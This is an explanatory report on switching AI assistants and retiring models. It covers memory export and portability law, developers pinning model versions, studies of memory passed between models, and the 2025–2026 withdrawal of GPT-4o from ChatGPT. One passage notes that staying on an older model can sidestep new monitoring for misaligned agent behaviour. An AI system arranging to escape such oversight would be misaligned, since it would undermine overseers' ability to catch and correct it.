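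| Fine-tuned weights | No | No |
| Knowledge of the old model's habits | No | No |

A summary contains conclusions without the exchanges behind them. If the translator moves hers, the new assistant may learn that one client wants literal translations but not that this began with a dispute over a single contract. An archive includes the dispute, but the new assistant has to find it and draw the conclusion again, so she would do best to take both. She could then upload her glossary and reconnect her mail in a few minutes, but she would still have to learn the new model's faults. The title of Shanklin (2026), *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, somewhat overstates what a user can keep.

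Nobody seems to have measured how much of an assistant's usefulness remains after an import, so the recoverable share, r, is a guess for any real user. An import can also carry over the old assistant's errors, because any false information in its memory will go into the summary with everything else.

The Center for Democracy & Technology has built Selective Memory, a tool that lets people choose which chatbot conversations to take to a new service. According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the tool reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude archive on the user's own computer and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep, blacks out details, and saves a clean file. The Center presents the tool as a demonstration meant to push AI companies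 to build something similar.

The tool currently takes a good deal of work to use. The user has to install Python, a programming language, and review conversations one by one, which takes longest for people with the longest histories. Its categories may also miss what matters most in some places. Tech and Social Cohesion mentions conflict zones, where a record of someone's religion or protest activity can be dangerous, and where the downloaded archive could itself put the user at risk at a checkpoint. Because the tool looks for sensitive topics, it would probably overlook a false or planted memory about a mundane one.

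### What European law covers

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form and to pass it to another company. The right applies when the company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators count observed data, such as activity logs, as data the person provided, but they exclude inferred profiles. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) notes that the right also excludes what a system generated, and that the law rarely forces a company to build an export button.

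This rule covers the messages a user typed, and probably any saved memory that merely repeats one of them. If the assistant has concluded from a year of chats that the translator is anxious about money, that is an inference, and her provider need not make it portable. The right of access in Article 15 also covers inferences, but it doesn't require a format that another assistant can load.

The Digital Markets Act goes further, but only for services of very large firms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. These services must offer free tools for moving the data that users provided or generated by using the service, with continuous, real-time access. The Act's list of service types includes virtual assistants, but the duty covers a particular AI assistant only if the Commission designates it. The duty's wording does not mention inferred profiles, so their status is less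 clear than under the GDPR.

Users may get more information by asking their old assistant for it than by using their legal right to data portability. Anthropic's prompt for importing memory asks the old assistant for "any context you've learned about me". This includes inferences, which Article 20 of the GDPR doesn't cover, though the old assistant doesn't have to answer fully. Article 20 also doesn't require the new provider to accept the data. As of April 2026, Google did not offer Gemini's import features in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, where users have a legal right to portability.

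Some users might be glad to leave behind what a model has inferred about them. In PRISM-X, participants rated the acceptability of personalization at an average of 74.2 out of 100 when it was based on preferences they had actively expressed, and 52.5 when it drew on things like chat history or psychological traits. Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a meeting at Stanford, recommends that any standard for portable memory distinguish what users declared from what a model inferred. It also finds that the technology needed to make portability rights meaningful does not yet exist at scale. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a nonprofit that works on moving data between services, has drafted part of that technology. DTI's *AI & Data Portability* describes a common format for exported conversations, including their context and metadata.

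### Why arriving is easier than leaving

Providers have more reason to help people join than to help them leave, and their products reflect this. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says that the months people spent teaching another AI should not go to waste. Claude has a dedicated import screen, but to export memories, the user asks Claude to write them out, or opens them in the settings, and then copies the text into a file.

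Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) predicts a substantial impact for advertisers.

The Stanford workshop's report warns that the companies best placed to build a detailed memory of a person also benefit most from not letting that memory move elsewhere. DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) similarly warns that AI companies will return to the old pattern of using people's data to keep them from leaving.

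So far, users are only partly locked in. Most major chatbots let them download their conversations, and the copy-and-paste method requires only that the old provider's assistant answer the question. Providers may also have some reason to cooperate, because each sometimes gains customers from the others. Lu and colleagues propose that a new provider discount transferred history according to its age, which would lower the cost of the first request. They suggest that easier switching could raise demand for all providers, or that providers could recover the lost income through a one-time transfer fee. But they modelled neither idea, and no provider offers such a discount.

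Many people already use several assistants, which is the best evidence against strong lock-in. Of the 170 active users who gave Awan and colleagues complete answers, 82.4% used two or more and 52.9% used three or more. These were enthusiasts, but Zou's figure of 43% who divide their tasks among assistants comes from a much broader sample. Someone who uses two assistants has already learned the quirks of both and has some memory stored in each, so they lose less by dropping one, and a provider that worsens its terms runs a greater risk of losing them.

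Using several products protects the user less than it seems to, because memory builds up separately in each one. If the translator does contracts in Claude and marketing texts in ChatGPT, moving the contracts to ChatGPT means teaching it about clients it has no information on. The wildlife photographer already used Claude alongside ChatGPT and Gemini, but still thought it would take a day to make Claude understand him.

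### When the user does not choose to move

Sometimes the provider forces a move. Komando (2026) warned on December 1, in *How to save your ChatGPT custom GPTs and Gemini Gems*, that two features people had used to build their own versions of ChatGPT and Gemini would soon be retired, and that some files would be lost in the transfer.

Personalized state can also pass to a new owner without the user switching providers. Character.AI, an AI companion chat service, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *AI Weekly* reported that the sale included the chat logs of 20 million users. Forty-two state attorneys general objected (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, November 2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI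 said that the service would keep running and that user data would transfer to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, December 2026).

An adult who does nothing should keep the same companions and history, so V hardly changes. The chance and size of any harm may change a lot, because a company the user never chose will hold the logs. A user who doesn't want to take that risk has to delete the history, and loses it unless they made a copy first.

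## Why do developers postpone model updates?

People who use ChatGPT or Gemini get a new model when the provider decides, but developers who build products on the same models have more control over the timing. Their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and each request names the model that should answer. According to *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in such software, an alias such as gpt-4o switches to a newer version whenever the provider updates it, while a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 keeps pointing to the same version. A developer who uses the dated name can postpone an update until the provider retires that version.

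Developers have good reasons to postpone a model update. Prompts that worked well can work worse after the update, the new model can be left with notes that lack information it needs, or a fine-tuned model can go out of service. But many developers also update late when they have almost nothing to lose, so a late update is weak evidence that they were trying to avoid such losses.

### Prompts that suited the old model

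Tursio, which makes a search tool for business databases, built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. The tool turns plain-English questions into database queries, and the team had refined its prompts until they passed every test. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same prompts passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, so it no longer filled in what the prompts left out. For example, when a question asked how something changed "over time", it could omit the step that sorts the results by date.

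The team wrote the missing rules into the prompts, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. Even a 2% failure rate matters because one search takes 33 model calls on average, and a fault in any of them can spoil the result. Tursio also had to migrate twice because it first moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then deprecated with three months' notice.

A better average score can hide faults like these. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 benchmark questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

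| Update | Benchmark | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
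| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The drop in following instructions came almost entirely from formatting. When Xu and Wu ignored surface differences in format, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. A person reading the answers might never notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often. Developers can easily miss such changes in testing, because asking each model a question only once is not enough to establish any of them. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still made mistakes, so easier everyday work would probably show fewer changes in either direction.

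Old prompts sometimes work well on new models. Verint, which sells customer-service software, runs a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. When the system's model, Claude 3 Haiku, approached retirement, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, tested 11 possible replacements. Six gave more correct answers than the old model on both test sets, with the old prompt or a lightly edited version. Rewriting the prompt for one replacement, by hand and with automatic tools, brought no clear overall improvement. The models the team chose matched or beat the old model's quality at a lower cost.

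Verint's main effort went into finding this out. Three people graded 146 answers by hand to check the automatic scoring, and the team had to rule out models that were too slow, broke the required output format or were unavailable in some regions. Casey and colleagues say that a forced migration happens roughly every 12 months and affects every product built on the retired model. In terms of the earlier rule, Verint lost little of V but incurred a substantial c, and it can expect to incur c again next year.

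### Memory written by the old model

A developer can rewrite a prompt. Memory is harder to fix, because the old model may have written it and left things out. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well a new model can use what its predecessor stored. They scripted 48 histories, each with 160 questions. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from training or guess them. They then compared four ways of storing the same history:

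- the raw text, which the model reads in full
- passages, where the software cuts up the raw text and fetches the eight pieces that best match each question
- notes, a summary that a model writes in its own words within a size limit
- fixed-schema records, where a model fills in facts in a set form, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date

Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote notes and records. Each then answered the questions twice, once from its own memory and once from the other's. The raw text and the passages served as controls because, unlike the notes and records, they do not depend on which model wrote the memory.

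Goyal and Ray define retained performance after a swap as

(accuracy with inherited memory − chance) / (accuracy with own memory − chance)

Qwen answered 47.19% of questions correctly with its own notes and 33.91% with Llama's. Chance accuracy is practically zero here, so Qwen's retained performance was 0.3391 / 0.4719, or about 72%. Llama did better with Qwen's notes (47.53%) than with its own (37.62%), so its retained performance was about 126%.

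| Memory | Model answering | Accuracy with own memory | Accuracy with inherited memory | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.62% | 47.53% | +9.91 points |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.19% | 33.91% | −13.28 points |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.56% | 84.45% | −0.11 points |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.78% | 98.80% | +0.02 points |

The notes differed mainly in how much they left out. In a trial run, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 64.5% even though they took up more space. Having the new model rewrite inherited notes in its own style did not help, which also suggests the problem was missing content.

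A developer deciding whether to update would want to compare the old model using its own notes with the new model using those same notes. If an agent that relied on Llama's notes had switched to Qwen, its accuracy would have fallen slightly, from 37.62% to 33.91%, even though Qwen was the stronger model, with 91% accuracy on the raw text against Llama's 71%. Switching from Qwen to Llama would have left accuracy almost unchanged at about 47%. In both cases, the quality of the notes limited how accurate the new model could be.

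Goyal and Ray made four predictions before collecting their main results, and the two about changing the writer failed. They had expected notes to lose more than five points of retained performance on average across both directions, and at least five points more than records lost. The gain in one direction cancelled the loss in the other. The case for records therefore depends on the results for each direction separately, and on a schema they designed around these particular histories, whereas real memories contain many things that nobody thought to put in a schema.

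Search indexes can also fail during an update. The software finds relevant passages with an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two embedding models give the same text different lists, so the software can't properly compare an old list with a new one. When Goyal and Ray replaced one version of an embedding model with the next, rebuilding the whole index raised accuracy from 42.57% to 54.47%, a gain of 11.90 points. Rebuilding only half of it gained 4.96 points, which is 58% less. The mixed index kept returning results without any warning, because both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers.

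Rebuilding the full index cost about 1.3 cents per history and restored at least 90% of the new model's normal accuracy, the target, every time. Records were almost as easy to rebuild, but notes were harder. When the new model had only the old notes to work from, it missed the target for all 48 histories, whether the switch was to Qwen or to Llama. With the raw history available, Qwen reached the target for 34 of the 48, at a typical cost of 76 cents. Llama reached it for none because it hit its output limit before finishing. Keeping the raw history therefore allows more repairs only if the new model can process it.

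These numbers are weak evidence of how large the loss is in current products. Both models have fewer than ten billion weights, and a stronger model might write much more complete notes. The histories were synthetic and short enough for the models to read in full, whereas a real assistant may have years of chats. The passage search was also basic. Evidence missing from the notes is a more general problem, because no model can recover a fact from notes that don't contain it.

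### Fine-tuned weights

The changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights work only in combination with that model's other weights. A new base model usually comes from a separate training run, so its weights have different values and are often arranged differently, and the old changes wouldn't work if copied into it. Customers of a closed model can't try copying them because the provider holds the weights.

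An organisation that kept its training examples can repeat the training, but only if the new model allows fine-tuning. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) roughly estimates the work involved, using public code on GitHub. Replacing a retired model took a median of 6 added lines of code in applications that only sent prompts, and 693 in fine-tuned applications. The second figure comes from only 62 cases, and lines of code don't measure the cost of training.

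OpenAI is now closing the self-serve platform on which its customers could do this retraining. OpenAI set three dates:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining active customers |

Existing fine-tuned models keep working after these dates, but each one stops when OpenAI shuts down its base model. Suppose a translation agency has fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its past contracts. It can keep training the model until 6 January 2027. The model stops working on 14 January, when OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but by then the agency will have no self-serve way to fine-tune it. The agency would have to put some of its examples in the prompt or take them to another provider.

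In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer asked whether the shutdown meant having "wasted money and compute". That money is a sunk cost, so the relevant cost now is that of getting equally good results from another model. A customer who can no longer fine-tune may be unable to get those results, however much they spend.

Microsoft sells the same OpenAI models through its own cloud service and keeps fine-tuned versions running about nine months longer than OpenAI does. According to Microsoft's retirement schedule, the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models retire in October 2026, but fine-tuned versions keep running until October 2027. Existing Microsoft customers can also continue training the fine-tuned versions until at least April 2027.

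Microsoft extended support for fine-tuned GPT-4o partly because, it said, not every customer had the capacity to retrain and evaluate a new model in the few months left. Microsoft also stood to gain customers. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft's davevoutila (2026) invited newcomers to bring their training data and reuse their OpenAI code. The offer covered data but not trained models, so a customer arriving from OpenAI would still have to train again, even on the same base model. New customers had until 31 March 2026 to sign up, five weeks before OpenAI announced that its own platform would close.

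Under the February announcement, fine-tuned GPT-4o would run until 31 March 2027, but Microsoft later moved the date to 1 October. Microsoft tells individual customers that it does not extend retirement dates, but it changed this one for everyone.

### How much warning providers give

Notice periods limit how long a developer can postpone an update. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for programming. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. These minimums apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and OpenAI sets no lower limit for such cases. Some customers can buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

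OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although it generally promises six, and it did not state a reason. In May, someone on the developer forum had reassured a worried customer that GPT-4.1 would get six months' notice.

When Microsoft launches a model, it sets a retirement date, normally 18 months later, and it sends developers a reminder at least 60 days before that date. It names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, saying that a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best option, so developers know the deadline long before they know which model they will have to move to. On standard plans, they can choose to update as soon as Microsoft adopts a new default version, only when the old version expires, or never. If they choose never, their application stops working when the model is retired. Like OpenAI,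 Microsoft reserves the right to withdraw a model sooner if the model has security or compliance problems.

In these policies, the disruption from losing state quite directly affects when providers withdraw a model. They keep it in service for months after deciding to replace it, partly because customers need time to rebuild what depends on it. The safety exceptions let providers disregard that disruption when a fault is serious enough, and each provider decides how serious it must be.

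### The case for and against pinning

*LLM Code Smells* treats the failure to pin a model version as a defect. If a developer uses an alias instead, the weights and safety filters can change without notice, and the developer can't tell which version produced a strange result. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new models behind the alias chat-latest in June, August and October 2026, and OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use.

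Xu and Wu's results also support pinning, but only for some updates. A developer on GPT-5.5 who needed exact formatting had a good reason to refuse GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer on GPT-5.4 who refused GPT-5.5 would have avoided new faults on 5% to 8% of the benchmark questions but missed reliable improvements on 8% to 17%. Keeping an old model can also leave users with less accurate answers. When Verint tested models on its own questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku was correct about 13 percentage points more often than Claude 3 Haiku, which it was due to replace.

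Results from a pinned model can still change. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its software prepared images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The model names stayed the same, but results on visual tasks improved, and OpenAI advised developers to rerun their evaluations. Developers also have to track when a pinned model will be retired, because an application that still requests it after that gets an error. Retirement seems to be an uncommon cause of failures, explaining 6 of 118 updates in Kim's hand-checked sample.

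The main safety objection to postponing updates is that an old model keeps its weaknesses. If someone finds a reliable way to make it leak data or ignore its instructions, every application pinned to that version stays exposed unless the developer or provider adds protection elsewhere. None of these studies measured such weaknesses, so the risk that pinned models add is unknown.

An update can also bring new limits. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. It also comes with monitoring that checks for signs of misaligned behaviour while an agent works and can stop a conversation for review. OpenAI lists both among the changes to consider before migrating. A developer who stays on an older model to protect tested prompts may avoid a safety measure without meaning to, and one who dislikes the monitoring can use protecting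 those prompts as an excuse not to update.

### How long developers wait

The best evidence on delay comes from Kim, who matched public code changes to the dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had shut models down. Kim found 3,933 changes involving models that were already gone. Two people checked a sample by hand, and Kim adjusted the results because many of the changes were not real migrations. An estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, and the median delay was 39 days.

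That figure does not mean that 82% of the applications had broken. Among the late migrations in the hand-checked sample, 40% repaired a failure, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some applications were probably not in use. Others failed without anyone noticing because their code hid the error, such as a dog-breed identifier that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

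Developers who get longer notice tend to update earlier. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building agents, and only 13% of migrations were late. Developers using Claude 3.5 Haiku got 62 days, and 97% of their migrations were late. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements, Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by 60% to 65%. But developers using a preview version of GPT-4 with vision had six months' notice and 97% of their migrations were also late, so notice can't be the whole explanation. Leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code, which may have made people plan ahead.

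Kim's data also allow a rough test of whether developers wait longer when they have more to lose:

| Type of application | Median lines of code added | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 6 | 73% |
| Agents and tools | 63 | 72% |
| Search over stored documents | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model | 693 | 65% |

Fine-tuned applications migrated slightly earlier than those that needed a six-line change, which suggests that the burden of rebuilding was not the main reason for delay. The percentages behind this comparison are not adjusted for false matches, and Kim could include only projects that eventually migrated, so an owner who abandoned an application when its fine-tuned model stopped would not be counted. Even so, the pattern fits inattention better than reluctance. In 94% of the migrations, the developer had to edit the source code to change the model. Some learned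 of the retirement from an error message, partly because notices can go to whoever created the account, who may be a contractor. Experience didn't make people plan ahead either. In 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although the later repairs came sooner.

When a provider retired a model, most developers stayed with that provider, often by switching to the successor it recommended. Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model went to a different provider.

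There is much less evidence on how long developers keep an old model while it still works. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the software-monitoring company Datadog, uses data from more than a thousand of its customers. In March 2026, 22% of them still used GPT-4o, almost two years after its release, and it was the most common model in the requests Datadog examined. By then OpenAI had withdrawn it from ChatGPT, where many users felt its removal as a personal loss. Datadog's customers were also quick to try new models. 17% of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its first month, and more than 70% used at least three models.

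Datadog's customers take running software more seriously than most companies do, so other companies may behave differently. The data show which models a company uses, but not how long any one application stayed on a version or why. A team may have kept GPT-4o because its prompts and memory depended on that model, or because the product worked and nobody had a reason to change it.

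## What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested, and removed it permanently in February 2026. ChatGPT users could choose only from the models OpenAI included in the menu, while developers could keep using GPT-4o for as long as OpenAI served it through the API.

Both times, OpenAI replaced the model and left users' stored data alone. The case therefore helps to distinguish losing what an assistant has saved about a person from losing the way it talks to them.

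### Two removals in six months

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the new default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o and throughout a Reddit question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon agreed to let Plus subscribers choose GPT-4o again, and said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

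A second dispute began in September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to a different model from the one the user had chosen when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. Turley called this a safety measure. Users started a new petition against the switching, but OpenAI kept it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

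On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back earlier because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said it had since improved newer models' personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

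Two weeks' notice is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice". Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3, according to its *Model release notes*.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model. A petition from early February pointed out that free users could not select GPT-4o, and that paying users had to switch back to it by hand because ChatGPT kept defaulting to GPT-5. The share among subscribers who had the option would be more informative, but OpenAI's announcement did not give it. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day.

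### The memories stayed, but the model changed

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users kept their conversations, projects, saved memories and custom instructions, but their conversations and projects now opened with a newer model. Custom GPTs moved automatically to the closest equivalent model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A user could reopen a year-old chat with every memory in place and get a reply that sounded different.

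For some users, losing GPT-4o meant losing the assistant they knew. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a post by a user who had named their assistant Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another user compared using a new ChatGPT model to meeting a new person.

Everyone got the same GPT-4o model, so its manner was not strictly personalized. But users differed in how well that manner suited them and in what they had learned about getting good answers from it. A user who had backed up everything in their account would still have lost the benefit of both.

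Wu's study gives some idea of how often people complained about each kind of loss. It covers 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. In 22,879 of these posts, people gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason given | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or continuity of the relationship | 37% |
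| Style and quality of the answers | 31% |
| Users' rights, or the fairness of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized support, memory or shared history | 11% |

Shared history comes last, and even that category includes practical help with work and study. This doesn't mean that people put a low value on memory, since they still had their memories and so had little reason to protest about losing them. The categories also overlap, with 63% of the posts about shared history also mentioning trust or the relationship. People may value their history with an assistant less when a different model is reading it.

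These percentages are provisional because Wu, who used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, has not finished checking the results. In a sample of 200 posts, one human researcher and a panel of five models agreed only moderately on the reasons. Of the six main reasons, they agreed least about shared history.

### Work, companionship and being forced

Lai looked more closely at the first days of the protest, using 1,482 English-language posts from X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all of them. About 13% expressed dependence on GPT-4o for work, 27% expressed attachment to it as a friend or companion, and about 6% expressed both. One person who ran a creative business called the model their partner and its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Many posts were too short or general to classify, and 59% fitted none of Lai's ten categories.

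Attachment and dependence explain why people were upset, but Lai wanted to know why they organised. The posts suggested that losing the choice mattered in itself, and Lai tested this by searching them for listed words and phrases. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or fair process, compared with 14.9% of the others. The two groups showed no clear difference in how often they used the language of friendship, grief and betrayal.

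The link between losing a choice and writing about rights seemed to come mostly from the angriest posts. When people used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also wrote about rights, though that is only 16 of 31 posts. When they described the lost choice more mildly, the rate was 14.6%, no higher than in posts that barely mentioned it. Lai links this to reactance, people's tendency to resist when someone openly takes a freedom away. Another possible explanation is that angry people tend to use both "forced" and "rights". Lai treats the result as an association and calls the higher rate in the 31 posts suggestive.

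In Wu's larger collection, users also seemed to care about how OpenAI made the decision. In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% in which they asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. They asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1%. Advance notice did not calm people much. They had none in August 2025 and two weeks in early 2026, yet posting peaked around the February removal.

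Neither study can show how many GPT-4o users were attached to it. People who didn't mind the change had no reason to use a protest hashtag, and those who posted may have exaggerated their grief for an audience. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, so a few frequent posters could shift the percentages.

The numbers also depend heavily on who is posting and how researchers classify the posts. For *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 reactions from the first 48 hours, over 90% of them from X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. The gap might equally reflect which Japanese and English speakers post on X, because Naito did not adjust for age, sex or how long people had used the model. Even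 the English figure is well above Lai's 27% from the same week.

### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by running the same 14 scripted conversations five times with each of three OpenAI models. The scripts covered situations such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a lonely person growing dependent on the AI. Each script had ten user messages, so the models produced 2,100 replies. An automated system scored every reply from 1 to 10.

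| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The other two rows show real changes. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising that someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice that it should have left to a professional.

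The gaps between the models were much larger in some scripts than on average. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes their distress. GPT-4o's crisis-detection score dropped to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o scored higher for advice safety in the panic-attack script, with 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

Keeman and Keeman's data don't establish their conclusion that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They instructed every model to "Be warm", which could hide the difference people complained about. They tested GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, although OpenAI said most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. According to Wu, OpenAI never released a dated API copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew, so the API version may also have differed slightly from it.

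The scoring has problems too. It came from a product made by the first author's company, and no human clinicians rated the replies for comparison. Most empathy scores were close to 9, which left little room for a better model to score higher. Each conversation began with no shared history and followed a fixed script, so the test could not detect anything that develops over months. Two replies can acknowledge someone's feelings equally well and still differ in humour, rhythm or tact. OpenAI accepted that some users preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

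Keeman and Keeman also suggest why people might remember GPT-4o so fondly. Its replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's, so it may have produced more of the exceptional moments that people remember. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it has no comparable following. They answer that o4-mini was mostly a developer tool and few people chatted with it. They did not test their explanation of GPT-4o's appeal on users.

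The crisis-detection result matters more for deciding when to withdraw a model. Users can tell whether an assistant feels warm, but it is hard for them to judge how often it misses signs of danger, especially if they are the ones in danger. If the test is right, some of the people who most wanted to keep GPT-4o were underestimating p, the chance that something was wrong with it.

### Protesting, staying, leaving and starting again

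The largest petition to keep GPT-4o began in April 2025, before OpenAI had withdrawn anything, and had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, eight months after the final removal. On 28 February 2026, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, with hundreds of paper cranes and messages about how the model had helped them. 量子位 points out that the campaign asked for less over time, first demanding the model back, then asking OpenAI to publish the weights, and finally asking it at least not to delete them.

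Most people evidently stayed with ChatGPT and used the newer models, though OpenAI's usage figures don't measure how many were happy about it. Some posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions, but nobody seems to have counted how many left.

Only 2.3% of the protesters' posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, including other companies' models and access to GPT-4o through the API. Lai also found few stories of people moving elsewhere. This may be because users who believe their companion exists only in GPT-4o see no point in taking its memories to Claude or Gemini, or because people who have moved stop posting about it.

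Both reactions also appeared earlier, when the companion app Soulmate closed. Jaime Banks studied how its users coped, and Lai summarises the findings. Users described the closure as a deletion, a departure or a death. Those who thought their companion could be moved tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to Soulmate grieved as if it had died.

Replika, another companion app, is closer to the GPT-4o case because the service continued while the companions' behaviour changed. In 2023, the company removed erotic role-play without deleting anyone's account, and some users experienced the change as their companion's death. A Harvard Business School study cited by Keeman and Keeman helps explain this reaction, as it found that Replika users rated their relationship with the AI as more satisfying than those with close friends, and only close family ranked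 higher.

Former GPT-4o users could approximate what they had lost by setting a newer model to a friendly tone, writing instructions that described the old style, or paying for the original through the API. No study has measured how many people tried these options, or whether an imitation satisfied them. Such research would be useful because users would lose much less when a model is withdrawn if they had a good imitation.

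### Should attachment count against withdrawing a model?

Naito argues that attachment makes AI systems harder to govern. Once many people regard a model as a companion, they experience even a safety update as the removal of someone close to them. Their anger makes the old model difficult to replace, so the provider may keep it in service despite known weaknesses. Naito therefore wants providers to measure attachment early and act before it becomes widespread, with gradual rollouts and a short period when both the old and new models are available.

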